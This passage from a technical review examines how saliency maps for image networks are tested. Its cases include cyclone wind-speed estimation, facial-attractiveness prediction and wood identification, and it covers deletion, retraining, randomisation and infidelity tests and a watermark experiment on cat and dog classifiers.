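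In the competition's own tutorial, *How to Use Deep Learning to Predict Tropical Storm Wind Speeds*, Glazer crops the images Dwivedi used from 366 to 128 pixels wide around the middle before training an example network. This discards 88% of each image's area, which makes sense only if the storm is usually near the middle. The tutorial and Lehmann and colleagues both describe the images as infrared, although Dwivedi calls them visible-light images. Dwivedi's networks therefore had access to the warmth of the eye, which the Dvorak technique measures.

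Dwivedi rotated almost half of his training images to help the networks generalise. Rotating a centred image leaves the eye of the storm in the middle. Glazer, in *Meet the winners of Wind-dependent Variables*, reports that the top three entries also used rotations and that the third-placed entry varied the crop too. A network would learn that a storm can be off-centre only if the crops weren't always centred.

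Some evidence suggests that the maps don't simply highlight the middle of every image. A fixed central blob wouldn't be shaped like a comma, and it wouldn't vary between ten networks as Dwivedi's maps do. For the fast storms, though, where the claim is about the eye, a map fixed on the middle would look nearly the same as a map of the eye.

### Separating the eye from the middle

The easiest addition is a baseline. At 2 km per pixel, an eye 40 km across covers about 314 of the 134,000 pixels in one of the competition's images. A randomly placed peak would hit it 0.2% of the time. A peak fixed at the centre of the image would hit it every time if the eye were always perfectly centred, and 86% of the time if the eye's position varied around the centre with a standard deviation of 5 pixels in each direction. A hit rate of 85% would therefore be far above chance but no better than always choosing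 the centre of the image.

The baseline should therefore be a central blob about as wide as the real Grad-CAM highlights, or the average map of other storms. On well-centred images, this baseline already scores almost as high a hit rate as possible, so the researcher has to shift the storm off-centre in the image to make the comparison useful.

**Shifted crops** do this. Glazer's example network uses a 128-pixel window, which can move up to 119 pixels in any direction and still stay inside the 366-pixel picture. One can then calculate

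$$b=\frac{\text{distance the map's peak moves}}{\text{distance the storm moves within the window}}$$

A map that follows the storm has $b$ near 1, and a map stuck to the middle has $b$ near 0.

The predicted wind speed also has to be recorded for each shifted image. If the Grad-CAM peak stays in the middle of the picture and the prediction hardly changes, the map is misleading. If the peak stays there but the prediction falls sharply, the network may depend on whatever is in the middle, which in a centred image is the eye. It would then be using the eye only when it is in the middle. Large shifts may also disturb the network simply because they are unlike anything in the training images, so it's best to start with small ones.

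Even if a map follows the storm perfectly, it may be highlighting the cold cloud around the eye rather than the eye itself. Storms without an eye help to separate the two, but comparing hurricanes with weak storms would combine the effect of the eye with that of everything else that changes with wind speed. The Dvorak ranges allow a better comparison, because a storm between 77 and 90 knots may have either an eye or a central dense overcast, so one can pair storms with the same wind speed and different patterns. If the maps of both look the same, the bright centre isn't specific to the eye. The maps should keep both positive and negative values, because a network that detects eyes may also give the centre a strong negative score when there is none.

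The two features can push the prediction in opposite directions. Suppose the cloud tops are at −70 °C out to 100 km from the centre, except in an eye with a radius of 20 km, where the temperature is 10 °C. The eye covers 4% of this disc and raises its average temperature by 3.2 degrees. A network that predicts a stronger storm when the average is colder would lower its estimate slightly because of the eye, whereas a forecaster using the Dvorak technique would raise it. Warming the eye slightly in the image and rerunning the network would show which way the prediction moves.

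## Facial attractiveness: three ways to rank the same facial regions

Radiologists and storm forecasters work from written rules that a saliency map can be compared with. Facial attractiveness has no such rules, only psychological theories about what people find attractive. Networks can still predict people's ratings of faces fairly accurately. *Is facial beauty in the eyes?* (Ibrahim, Ugail and Ugail, 2025) uses three methods to rank parts of the face by their importance to such networks: saliency maps, permuting one region across the photographs, and training separate networks on single regions.

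The photographs come from two public collections of rated faces, SCUT-FBP5500 and MEBeauty. SCUT-FBP5500 has 5,500 photographs, with 2,000 each of Asian men and Asian women and 750 each of Caucasian men and Caucasian women. The target is a face's mean rating on a scale from 1 to 5. *DisFace3DNet* (Rao, Luximon and Zhang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between these ratings and its own network's predictions for photographs outside the training set.

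### Where the map puts weight

Ibrahim and colleagues call their first measure Region Attribution. It starts from XRAI (eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals), which divides an image into patches and scores whole patches instead of single pixels. The score of a patch $R$ is

$$A_R=\sum_{p\in R}\mathrm{IG}_p$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_p$ is the integrated-gradients score of pixel $p$. *An Explainable Web-Based Diagnostic System for Alzheimer’s Disease*, which applies XRAI to brain scans, explains that this pooling removes much of the noise in pixel scores. Ibrahim and colleagues then aggregated the XRAI map over predefined facial regions, so that each region gets a score for each face. *FaceX* (2024) does something similar for classifiers, with 19 regions and accessories.

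The XRAI patches don't have to match the facial regions. If a patch covers part of the nose and part of the cheek, its score doesn't show which one it came from. The size of a region also matters, as it did for the bones of the hand. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) gives an example from face recognition networks. The general face area had the largest share of the total positively activated area, followed by hair, background and nose, and every other region had less than 3%. Among the top 1% of pixels, the nose had more than 20% for most of the networks, and the shares of the eyes and eyebrows also rose. Ranking by total saliency and ranking by peak saliency can therefore put different regions first for the same network.

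### What the network needs

The second measure is permutation importance. To apply it to noses, one gives every face the nose from another, randomly chosen photograph, runs the same network again and measures how much worse the predictions get:

$$I_r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}L\left(y_n,f(x_n^{(r)})\right)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}L\left(y_n,f(x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_n^{(r)}$ is photograph $n$ with region $r$ replaced, $y_n$ is its true rating, and $L$ is a penalty such as the squared error. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanation methods in medical imaging, notes that researchers usually permute groups of pixels, because permuting pixels one by one would take too much computation and give less meaningful results.

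Region Attribution scores the regions of each face separately, while permutation scores them once for the network over a whole dataset. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls these local and global methods. A network may depend heavily on noses in general, yet a particular nose may receive almost no attribution because it is close to the reference input.

Permutation also has the advantage of using the true ratings. A saliency map shows whatever moves the prediction, even in the wrong direction, whereas a region gets a high permutation score only if replacing it makes the predictions less accurate. However, a transplanted nose may leave a visible seam or a jump in skin colour, and the network may respond to that. Swapping noses only between people of the same group with similar ratings and skin tones would test this. If the error rises almost as much as with random noses, much of the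 score probably comes from the editing.

### What information a region contains

For the third measure, Ibrahim and colleagues trained separate networks on isolated regions. If a network sees only noses, its accuracy at predicting ratings is a lower limit on how much information about the rating a nose contains, because a better network might extract more.

This measure doesn't examine the full-face network. It is closest to Chen and colleagues' bone age networks trained on crops of the hand. Here too, a crop may keep details that a picture of the whole face loses.

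The information may also have little to do with the region itself. If the four groups in SCUT-FBP5500 have different average ratings, a network could gain some accuracy by recognising the group from a nose and predicting the group's average. Calculating the accuracy within each group would remove this advantage.

### Two regions with the same information

The three rankings in Ibrahim and colleagues' study differed slightly, but the eyes and nose came out as crucial in all three. The rankings could have differed much more without any being wrong.

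Suppose that the eyes and the nose always carry exactly the same information. Let $e$ be the number of points above 3 that the eyes indicate, and $n$ the number that the nose indicates. In every real face, $e=n$ and both are correct. A network has learned

$$f=3+0.8e+0.2n$$

so its predictions are perfect. Take a face rated 4 and compare it with an average face rated 3. The eyes contribute 0.8 points to the difference and the nose 0.2.

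If we give this face someone else's eyes, the prediction is off by 0.8 times the difference between the two people's ratings. If the squared difference between the ratings of two randomly chosen faces averages 1, permuting the eyes raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.8², or 0.64, while permuting the noses raises it to only 0.04. Yet a network trained on either the eyes or the nose alone would predict the ratings perfectly.

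| Measure | Eyes | Nose |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the difference between 4 and 3 | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Increase in mean squared error after permutation | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mean squared error of a network trained on this region alone | 0 | 0 |

The eyes are four times as important as the nose by the first measure, sixteen times as important by the second, and equally important by the third. All three results are correct. Another network could give the eyes a weight of 0.2 and the nose 0.8 and make the same predictions for every real face, but the nose would rank first by the first two measures.

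These two networks give different outputs only when $e$ and $n$ differ, which never happens in a real face in this example. Permutation creates such faces, so it partly measures the network's response to combinations that don't occur.

With a third redundant region, permutation can miss the importance of all three. Suppose the mouth also indicates the rating perfectly, and the network uses the median of the three values. If we permute any one region, the other two still agree, so the prediction doesn't change. Each region gets a permutation score of zero, although each is enough to determine the rating. Permuting two regions together would reveal that the network depends on them.

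The agreement between the three rankings in the real study is therefore stronger evidence than a saliency map alone. A region with no information about the ratings should rank low on the other two measures, so the maps are unlikely to have highlighted the eyes and nose only because these stand out in the centre of a photograph. But all three measures could still rank the eyes highly because of make-up, or anything else in the region that varies with the ratings.

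### Dividing the face differently

The list of regions also limits the possible rankings. Rao and colleagues' network calculates separate scores for facial shape, skin, hair, light, background, expression and pose, using a three-dimensional reconstruction of the face for most of them. It has no component for the eyes or the nose, so it can't rank them separately. The network adds the seven weighted scores to a constant and keeps the result between 1 and 5, so each component contributes a known number of rating points before that limit is applied. The contributions of skin, hair and facial shape varied most.

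This is consistent with the finding about eyes and noses, because "the nose matters" and "skin matters" could describe the same pixels. The nose region of the picture contains parts of at least three components, since it shows the nose's shape, its skin and the light falling on it.

However, the ranking of the seven scores partly reflects how Rao and colleagues designed them, not only what the ratings depend on. They used labels from GPT-5.5, a language model, to guide what each component measures. They also added a training penalty that pushes the shape, skin, hair, light and background scores towards varying by similar amounts. People's judgements agreed with the direction of the scores for shape, skin and hair, but less well for expression.

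### Comparing Grad-CAM with the photograph alone

Eyes and noses stand out in a photograph whether or not a network uses them. In *Visualization of Facial Attractiveness Factors Using Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, Sano (2022) trained a convolutional network to predict attractiveness and compared trends in its Grad-CAM maps with those in saliency maps from two methods that use only the image, not the network or the attractiveness ratings. The spectral residual method finds parts of an image that depart from its overall frequency pattern, and the fine-grained method finds places that differ from their surroundings.

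If Grad-CAM highlights the same places as these maps, its agreement with a theory of beauty could come from visual salience, meaning how strongly a structure stands out regardless of what the network has learned. That explanation is less likely if Grad-CAM highlights different places. An overlap wouldn't prove that the network ignores these places, since eyes can be both conspicuous and informative. The experiments with watermarked photographs described below separate conspicuousness from informativeness by controlling what stands out.

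Sano concludes that the results support the psychological finding that sexual dimorphism (the typical differences between male and female faces) influences attractiveness. A Grad-CAM map is weak evidence for this, because a highlighted jaw doesn't show whether a more masculine jaw would raise the rating.

Changing the face is a more direct test. *Analyzing VGG-19's Bias in Facial Beauty Prediction* trained six networks on 6,848 rated faces from four databases. The researchers expected higher ratings for men's faces made more masculine, women's faces made more feminine, and faces of either sex made more symmetrical. Because they predicted which way each rating should move, the network's output can contradict them.

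### Putting many faces on one map

In a photograph, the same facial feature can appear in different places depending on how the person holds their head. Averaging ordinary saliency maps would blur these features together. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, solve this by transferring every map to the same standard face:

1. Fit a three-dimensional face model to the photograph, so that each point on the model matches a point in the photograph and one on the standard face.
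2. Cover a small patch around each point in the photograph and record how much the network's confidence drops.
3. Add the drop to the corresponding patch of the standard face.
4. Divide each pixel's total by the number of times it was covered.
5. Average the resulting maps over many photographs.

The fourth step corrects for the uneven spacing of the model's points in a flat picture. The points are denser at the sides of a frontal face, where the surface curves away, so these areas get inflated scores without the correction. In John and colleagues' example, the nose is highlighted only after the correction.

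They chose masking because Grad-CAM and two related methods most often highlighted the middle of the face, whatever the task. In *Deep Face Algorithms*, John, Jawahar and Balasubramanian give an example of a face with smiling lips and crying eyes, where Grad-CAM fails to pick out the relevant parts.

John and colleagues tested their maps on five tasks, including age recognition but not attractiveness. The general pattern was visible after 100 images, and the average map hardly changed after 1,000. They take this to suggest that face networks consistently rely on a few features, but an average can stabilize even when the individual maps differ a lot. If the score at one point varies between faces with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 1,000 independent faces has a standard error of 0.3/√1000, or about 0.01.

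For an attractiveness network, one can record the change in the predicted rating instead of the drop in confidence. Covering the nose may lower one person's rating and raise another's, and these changes cancel when averaged, so it's best to draw a second map of the average absolute change.

The canonical maps also revealed a bias in gender recognition networks trained on celebrity photographs. The corners of the eyes were important because the networks relied on eye make-up.

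### Ratings and the people who gave them

An attractiveness network learns how particular people rated particular photographs, so Rao and colleagues limit their scores to the population and rating conditions of SCUT-FBP5500. *Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness* (2019) reports that judgements of attractiveness vary between cultures, between people, and even within the same person. The mean rating hides much of this variation. A face that everyone rates 3 has the same target as a face that half the raters rate 1 and the other half rate 5. *Facial Beauty Analysis Using Distribution Prediction and CNN Ensembles* (Ibrahim, Ugail and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by predicting the distribution of ratings.

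A saliency map concerns how a network predicts the ratings and doesn't show how the raters arrived at them. Suppose the raters judged mostly by skin, and the network picked up skin texture from the area around the eyes. The map would highlight the eyes and the predictions could be accurate, even though the raters might have paid no special attention to the eyes.

Evidence from people doesn't fully close this gap either. In *The Crucial Role of the Eyes in Predicting Facial Attractiveness from Parts*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how people predict the attractiveness of a whole face from part of it. This task is the human counterpart of a single-region network, so the eyes may be important in both because of how much information they contain. The study doesn't establish what people use when they can see the whole face. The study of image authenticity ratings discussed later tests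 more closely whether findings about a network apply to human judgement.

Some theories of beauty rely on symmetry or averageness (closeness to a typical face). Like the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm in the blood cell study, these properties have no location for a saliency map to highlight. *Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness* reports that symmetry, averageness and sexual traits play only a limited role in attractiveness.

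Medical readers may still expect much more from these maps. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation*, a review for clinicians, suggests using Grad-CAM to verify that a network emphasises culturally appropriate features rather than defaulting to Eurocentric standards. But to find out whether the network rates narrow noses higher than broad ones, a clinician would have to change the width of the nose in the photograph and see whether the predicted rating rises or falls.

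## Wood identification and the tests of faithfulness

Unlike facial attractiveness, wood identification has a detailed written scheme. The International Association of Wood Anatomists has published a list of 163 structural features for identifying wood under a microscope, and databases use it to describe about 8,700 timbers. In *Challenging the Black Box*, Nieradzik, Stephani and colleagues (2024) compared saliency maps with features that wood experts had marked, and ran faithfulness tests that don't need an expert.

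Nieradzik and colleagues used a classifier, not a regression network, to sort microscope images of hardwood fibre material into nine species. Networks of this type have matched human experts at the task. The researchers chose 270 images in which the key features were easy to see, and wood anatomists marked those features. The researchers then computed five kinds of saliency map: input gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Smooth Grad-CAM++. Score-CAM weights the feature maps by their measured effect on the output instead of by gradients. Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages a variant of Grad-CAM over noisy copies of the image.

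They compared the maps pixel by pixel using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two maps rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. Pairs of methods had an average correlation of only 0.17. The highest was 0.40, between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which both use the network's last feature maps. Input gradients matched the experts' markings best, at 0.26, and Smooth Grad-CAM++ worst, at 0.01. The five methods' average correlation with the experts was also 0.17, so the maps agreed with the experts about as well as with each other.

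As in the chest X-ray test, the low agreement with experts could be due to the network, the maps or both. The best method also depends on the measure. Grad-CAM was closest to the experts by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats each pixel's score as a probability that the pixel is important. Maps for a second classifier, which recognises seven fertiliser treatments in drone photographs of winter wheat and rye, were even less consistent, with an average correlation of 0.10.

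### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test checks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest affect the output most:

1. Rank the pixels by their saliency.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fill, such as black.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the output.
4. Repeat with the next pixels until the image is blank.
5. Plot the output against the share of pixels deleted and calculate the area under the curve.

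If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $L$ equal steps, the area is roughly the average output:

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(k)}\right)$$

For a classifier, $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, so a small area means the output fell quickly. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the real pixels back, most salient first, and a large area is better.

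In the wood study, the two tests favoured different methods:

| Map | Correlation with experts | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Score-CAM | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Experts' markings | – | 0.69 | 0.89 |

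Input gradients ranked first of the five methods on the deletion test and last on the insertion test, probably because their highest scores are scattered over the image. Deleting scattered pixels damages the texture everywhere, while inserting them produces only speckles. Inserting the pixels that Grad-CAM scores highest produces a connected patch of wood, which looks more like the training images. On the fertiliser images, Grad-CAM ranked first on both tests.

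The experts' markings came last on both tests. Nieradzik and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned different features, or that the tests may be unsuitable. The markings may also be disadvantaged because, as in the retina study, an outline leaves much of the deletion order arbitrary.

If a map does better than a random order, replacing its highest-ranked pixels with that fill does affect the output. This doesn't show whether the output changed because the network lost evidence or because the altered image is unlike anything in its training data. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) measured how far deletion moves an image from the original. With Grad-CAM maps, blacking out half the pixels moved the image more than 100 times as far as changing a single pixel from white to black.

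Such unfamiliar images can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from the large public ImageNet collection with the mean colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, so the original network failed mainly because the altered photographs were unfamiliar.

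### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Draw a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the most salient pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other shares, and compare the results with removing pixels at random.

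They applied the test to 18 ways of computing importance on three sets of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with an artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 inputs carried information. They removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this bad ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

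A large drop in accuracy after retraining shows that the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. It doesn't prove that the original network used this information, because the test measures the retrained network. A small drop is also ambiguous, because a network retrained without the carpals could estimate bone age from the finger joints instead, even if the original network relied entirely on the carpals.

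A ROAR score also depends partly on how the removed pixels are arranged. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, and the researchers suspected this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. When they smoothed their own maps, without changing the network, the difference largely disappeared.

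The shape of the removed area can even reveal the target value. Suppose a saliency map highlights the eye of a tropical cyclone whenever there is one. After removal, images of strong storms have a blank disc in the middle, and the new network can learn that a disc means high wind speed. The error would then stay low even though the map had highlighted an important feature.

For a regression network, one replaces accuracy with the average error, in months or knots. The ambiguities remain the same.

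### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ask whether a map depends on what the network has learned at all. Their first test destroys the learned weights:

1. Draw a saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and draw the map again.
3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
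4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

The second test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can only memorise the training images, because the shuffled labels have no real relation to them, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If its maps look like those of the properly trained network, the maps can't explain the relation that network learned between image and label.

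Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed in these experiments, which used classifiers. Guided backpropagation failed the first test because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. In the second test its maps did change, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image. These results matter for two studies described earlier. The leaf counting study used guided backpropagation as one of its two methods, and in the other study its maps overlapped best with the experts' outlines of diabetic retinopathy.

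Adebayo and colleagues found that randomising a network's top layers scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients scores almost immediately, but the bird in their example photograph stayed visible in the map. The method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from a reference image, so with a black reference image, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. On a hand X-ray with a black background, even an untrained network would produce a map in the shape of a hand.

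Passing a randomisation test shows that a saliency map depends on the weights or the labels, but not that it marks the right places. If we turned every input-gradient map upside down, the maps would still change with the weights, but they would point to the wrong places. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far when it takes the low similarity between maps before and after randomisation to suggest that its maps highlight the parts of the image the model uses.

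Both tests can be used beyond classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that find objects in an image. For bone age, one would shuffle the ages among the X-rays, train a network until it had memorised the shuffled ages, and compare its maps with those of the network trained on the correct ages. The comparison should keep the signs, since absolute values can hide the kind of change found with integrated gradients.

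### How reliable the scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied how consistently deletion-type scores rank saliency methods. They used a network that classifies tiny photographs into ten classes, four saliency methods, and an edge detector that doesn't use the network. They deleted pixels in order from most to least salient and, in a separate test, from least to most salient. In the second test, a good map should keep the output high for longer.

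Replacing the most salient pixels first and replacing the least salient first gave opposite rankings of the methods. When the least salient pixels were replaced first, the edge detector was among the best methods. An edge detector gives low scores to flat areas of colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information. The rankings also depended on the replacement colour. When the most salient pixels were replaced first, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked highest with the average colour, but SHAP ranked highest with random colours.

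Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on different images. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Without the edge detector, it was 0.37. A method that wins on average may therefore do badly on the particular X-ray a doctor is looking at. The study covers only one network and one dataset, so it shows that these scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

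A useless map can also score well on some metrics. Average drop, for example, measures how much confidence the network loses when all the pixels except those a map ranks as important are darkened. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested this metric with a fake map that marked everything as important except the top-left corner. The image hardly changed, so the fake map got the best score. They also tested plausibility by comparing maps with where people looked. A fixed blob in the centre of the image had a correlation of 0.35 with gaze, higher than most real methods, including Grad-CAM at 0.28.

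More recent studies haven't settled which score to trust. A 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) still describes the choice of metric as contentious. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation in an experiment with 166 people. Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, did best on mathematical metrics of faithfulness and other properties, such as stability and simplicity. Grad-CAM helped people most with judging the classifier, and people's trust didn't differ between the methods.

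Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. They tested ten methods on four types of classifier and three datasets, and the trends stayed the same whether they filled the deleted areas with black, blur or noise. This suggests the fill matters less in some settings than it did in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment. But stable trends over a dataset don't guarantee a stable ranking for each image.

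### When the output can move either way

If masking a region lowers a classifier's probability for "melanoma", the region supported that answer. In regression, masking an important region can raise or lower the output. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a benchmark for networks and other models that use tabular data instead of images, therefore makes two changes for regression. It ranks inputs by the absolute value of their attributions, because signed scores would put inputs with a strong negative effect last, although they may matter more than most of the others. For several of its tests, it also records the absolute change in the output.

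Suppose a network predicts a bone age of 120 months for a child whose true bone age is 130. Masking region A changes the prediction to 132, and masking region B changes it to 110. Which region is more important depends on what we measure:

| Measure | Region A | Region B | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the output | −12 months | 10 months | B |
| Absolute change in the output | 12 months | 10 months | A |
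| Added error | −8 months | 10 months | B |

Masking A reduces the error from 10 months to 2, yet A has the larger effect on the output. A saliency map should explain the network's prediction even when that prediction is wrong, so a test of faithfulness should measure the change in output, not the added error. The added error shows whether the region helps the network predict accurately, as the permutation test did for faces.

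Absolute changes cause a different problem when we delete several regions in a row. If the effects of A and B add up, deleting both gives 122 months. The absolute change is 12 months after the first deletion but only 2 after the second, although the map ranked both regions correctly. Drawing two curves is clearer. For the first, we delete only regions with positive scores, strongest first, and the output should fall. For the second, we start again from the full image and delete only regions with negative scores, and the output should rise. Grad-CAM with a ReLU can provide only the first curve.

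The direction that matters also depends on the reference value, as in "why 120 and not 100?". Elisha and colleagues similarly note that most tests for classifiers evaluate explanations of why the network answered "husky", while a user may want to know why it answered "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". For such comparisons, Elisha and colleagues propose tracking the difference between the two probabilities as deletion proceeds.

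The fill needs more care in regression as well. A deletion curve always ends at the output for a blank image, which could be any number for a regression network. If a blank image gives 150 months, deletion will eventually raise a prediction of 120, whatever the map. Sithakoul and colleagues fill with zero because this tends to bring a network's output close to zero, but they call for more research on the choice. Black is a poor choice for bone age. A very young child has few visible carpals, so blacking out the carpals may make the wrist look like a baby's. The prediction could then fall because the black area itself suggests a low age. A researcher should therefore repeat the test with several fills and compare each curve with random deletion on the same image.

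### Infidelity

The infidelity test keeps both the sign and the size of each score. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced it, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the definition as

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I-\left[f(x)-f(x-I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\phi$ is the saliency map written as a list of scores, and $I$ is a change that we subtract from the image. The test has four steps:

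1. Draw a random change $I$ from a chosen distribution, such as random masks or noise.
2. Use the map to predict how much the output will fall, which is $\phi^\top I$.
3. Make the change, run the network and measure the actual fall, $f(x)-f(x-I)$.
4. Square the difference between the two, and average over many changes.

A perfect map has an infidelity of zero. In the bone age example, each region can be treated as an input that is 1 when visible and 0 when masked. A map with scores of −12 for A and +10 for B predicts the effect of each single mask exactly. Suppose that masking both regions gives 125 months. The map predicts a fall of −2, the actual fall is −5, and the squared error is 9, so the average over the three masks is 3. If we replaced the scores with their absolute values, 12 and 10, the squared errors would be 576, 0 and 729, with an average of 435. Absolute values can help in a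 ranking test, but they are unsuitable for this one.

Infidelity suits regression well because it works directly in the units of the prediction, such as months or knots, but it also requires saliency scores in those units. Without rescaling, a Grad-CAM map that runs from 0 to 1 will do badly even if it ranks the regions correctly.

A low infidelity shows that the map predicts how the output responds to the chosen kind of change, but the network may respond differently to other kinds. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing methods are the best explanation for some choice of the change $I$, so this choice can decide which method scores best. With very small changes, the input gradient has an advantage because it describes exactly how the output responds to them. Small changes also keep the image close to the training data, but they can't show what would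 happen if a whole bone were missing.

The infidelity test can also disagree with other tests on regression tasks. Sithakoul and colleagues compared six attribution methods on a neural network trained on data about diamonds. The input gradient had the lowest infidelity, at 0.098, but the worst result on a test that correlates attributions with changes in the output, at 0.30. An estimate of the Shapley value had the best correlation, at 0.88, with an infidelity of 0.102. All six infidelity scores lay between 0.098 and 0.107, so the correlation test separated the methods much more clearly.

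### Human attention as a saliency map

Researchers can run a deletion test on any ranking of pixels, including one based on where people look. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, used eye-tracking data for 144 ImageNet photographs. In one task, people named the object in each photograph, and in another they explained why the photograph showed that object. The researchers made attention maps by blurring the points people had looked at, then tested the maps as if they were explanations of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception.

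The human maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps on both deletion and insertion. A map of where people look is highly plausible by definition, so a more plausible map isn't necessarily more faithful. The maps from the explanation task were more faithful than those from the naming task. Liu and colleagues suggest that people look at just enough to name an object, but at more of the relevant features when they have to explain their answer.

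They then built a version of Grad-CAM with eight adjustable parameters and trained it to produce maps like the human ones. For the classifiers, the new maps were more similar to human attention than ordinary Grad-CAM maps but in most cases slightly less faithful, so choosing the method that agreed better with people would usually have meant choosing the less faithful one.

The result was mostly the opposite for two object detectors, which find vehicles and people in driving scenes. Maps of where people looked while searching for vehicles were usually more faithful than the gradient-based maps. Training the adjustable method on human attention also improved both plausibility and faithfulness in most comparisons. This may be because a detector has to respond to each vehicle, and people searching for vehicles have to look at them too.

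Bone age networks could resemble either case. A researcher could find out which by applying the same deletion test to the saliency maps and to radiologists' gaze or markings, with a random deletion order for comparison.

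## Watermarked photographs: maps that follow what stands out

An edge detector and a fixed central blob did well on some of the tests above without using a network, so real saliency maps may also highlight some structures mainly because they stand out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* using photographs of cats and dogs. They controlled how much a conspicuous watermark revealed about the animal during training, and checked whether the maps reflected this.

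They chose a watermark because one featured in a well-known success for saliency maps. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared more often in one class than in the other. Nobody had checked whether the map would also highlight the watermark for a network that didn't rely on it, though the result is often taken as proof that such maps reveal what a network has learned.

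### Three ways to train the same classifier

Clark and colleagues used 4,800 pictures each of dogs and cats. The watermark, a translucent logo with some text near the top of the picture, covered 12% of the pixels. In one training setting it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another on half of all images, and in the last on none. They trained 25 networks per setting and tested each network on all three kinds of image.

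They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that the network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. A network that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark tied to class | Tested with watermark on half of all images | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of all images | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
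| On none | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it no longer indicated the class. The networks in the middle row did equally well on all three kinds of image. A map that shows what a network has learned should therefore assign very different importance to the watermark in these two cases.

### What the maps highlighted

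Clark and colleagues drew maps with integrated gradients, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation). They took the absolute values of the pixel scores and divided the mean for the watermark by the mean for the whole image. A ratio of 2 means the average watermark pixel gets twice as much importance as the average pixel in the image.

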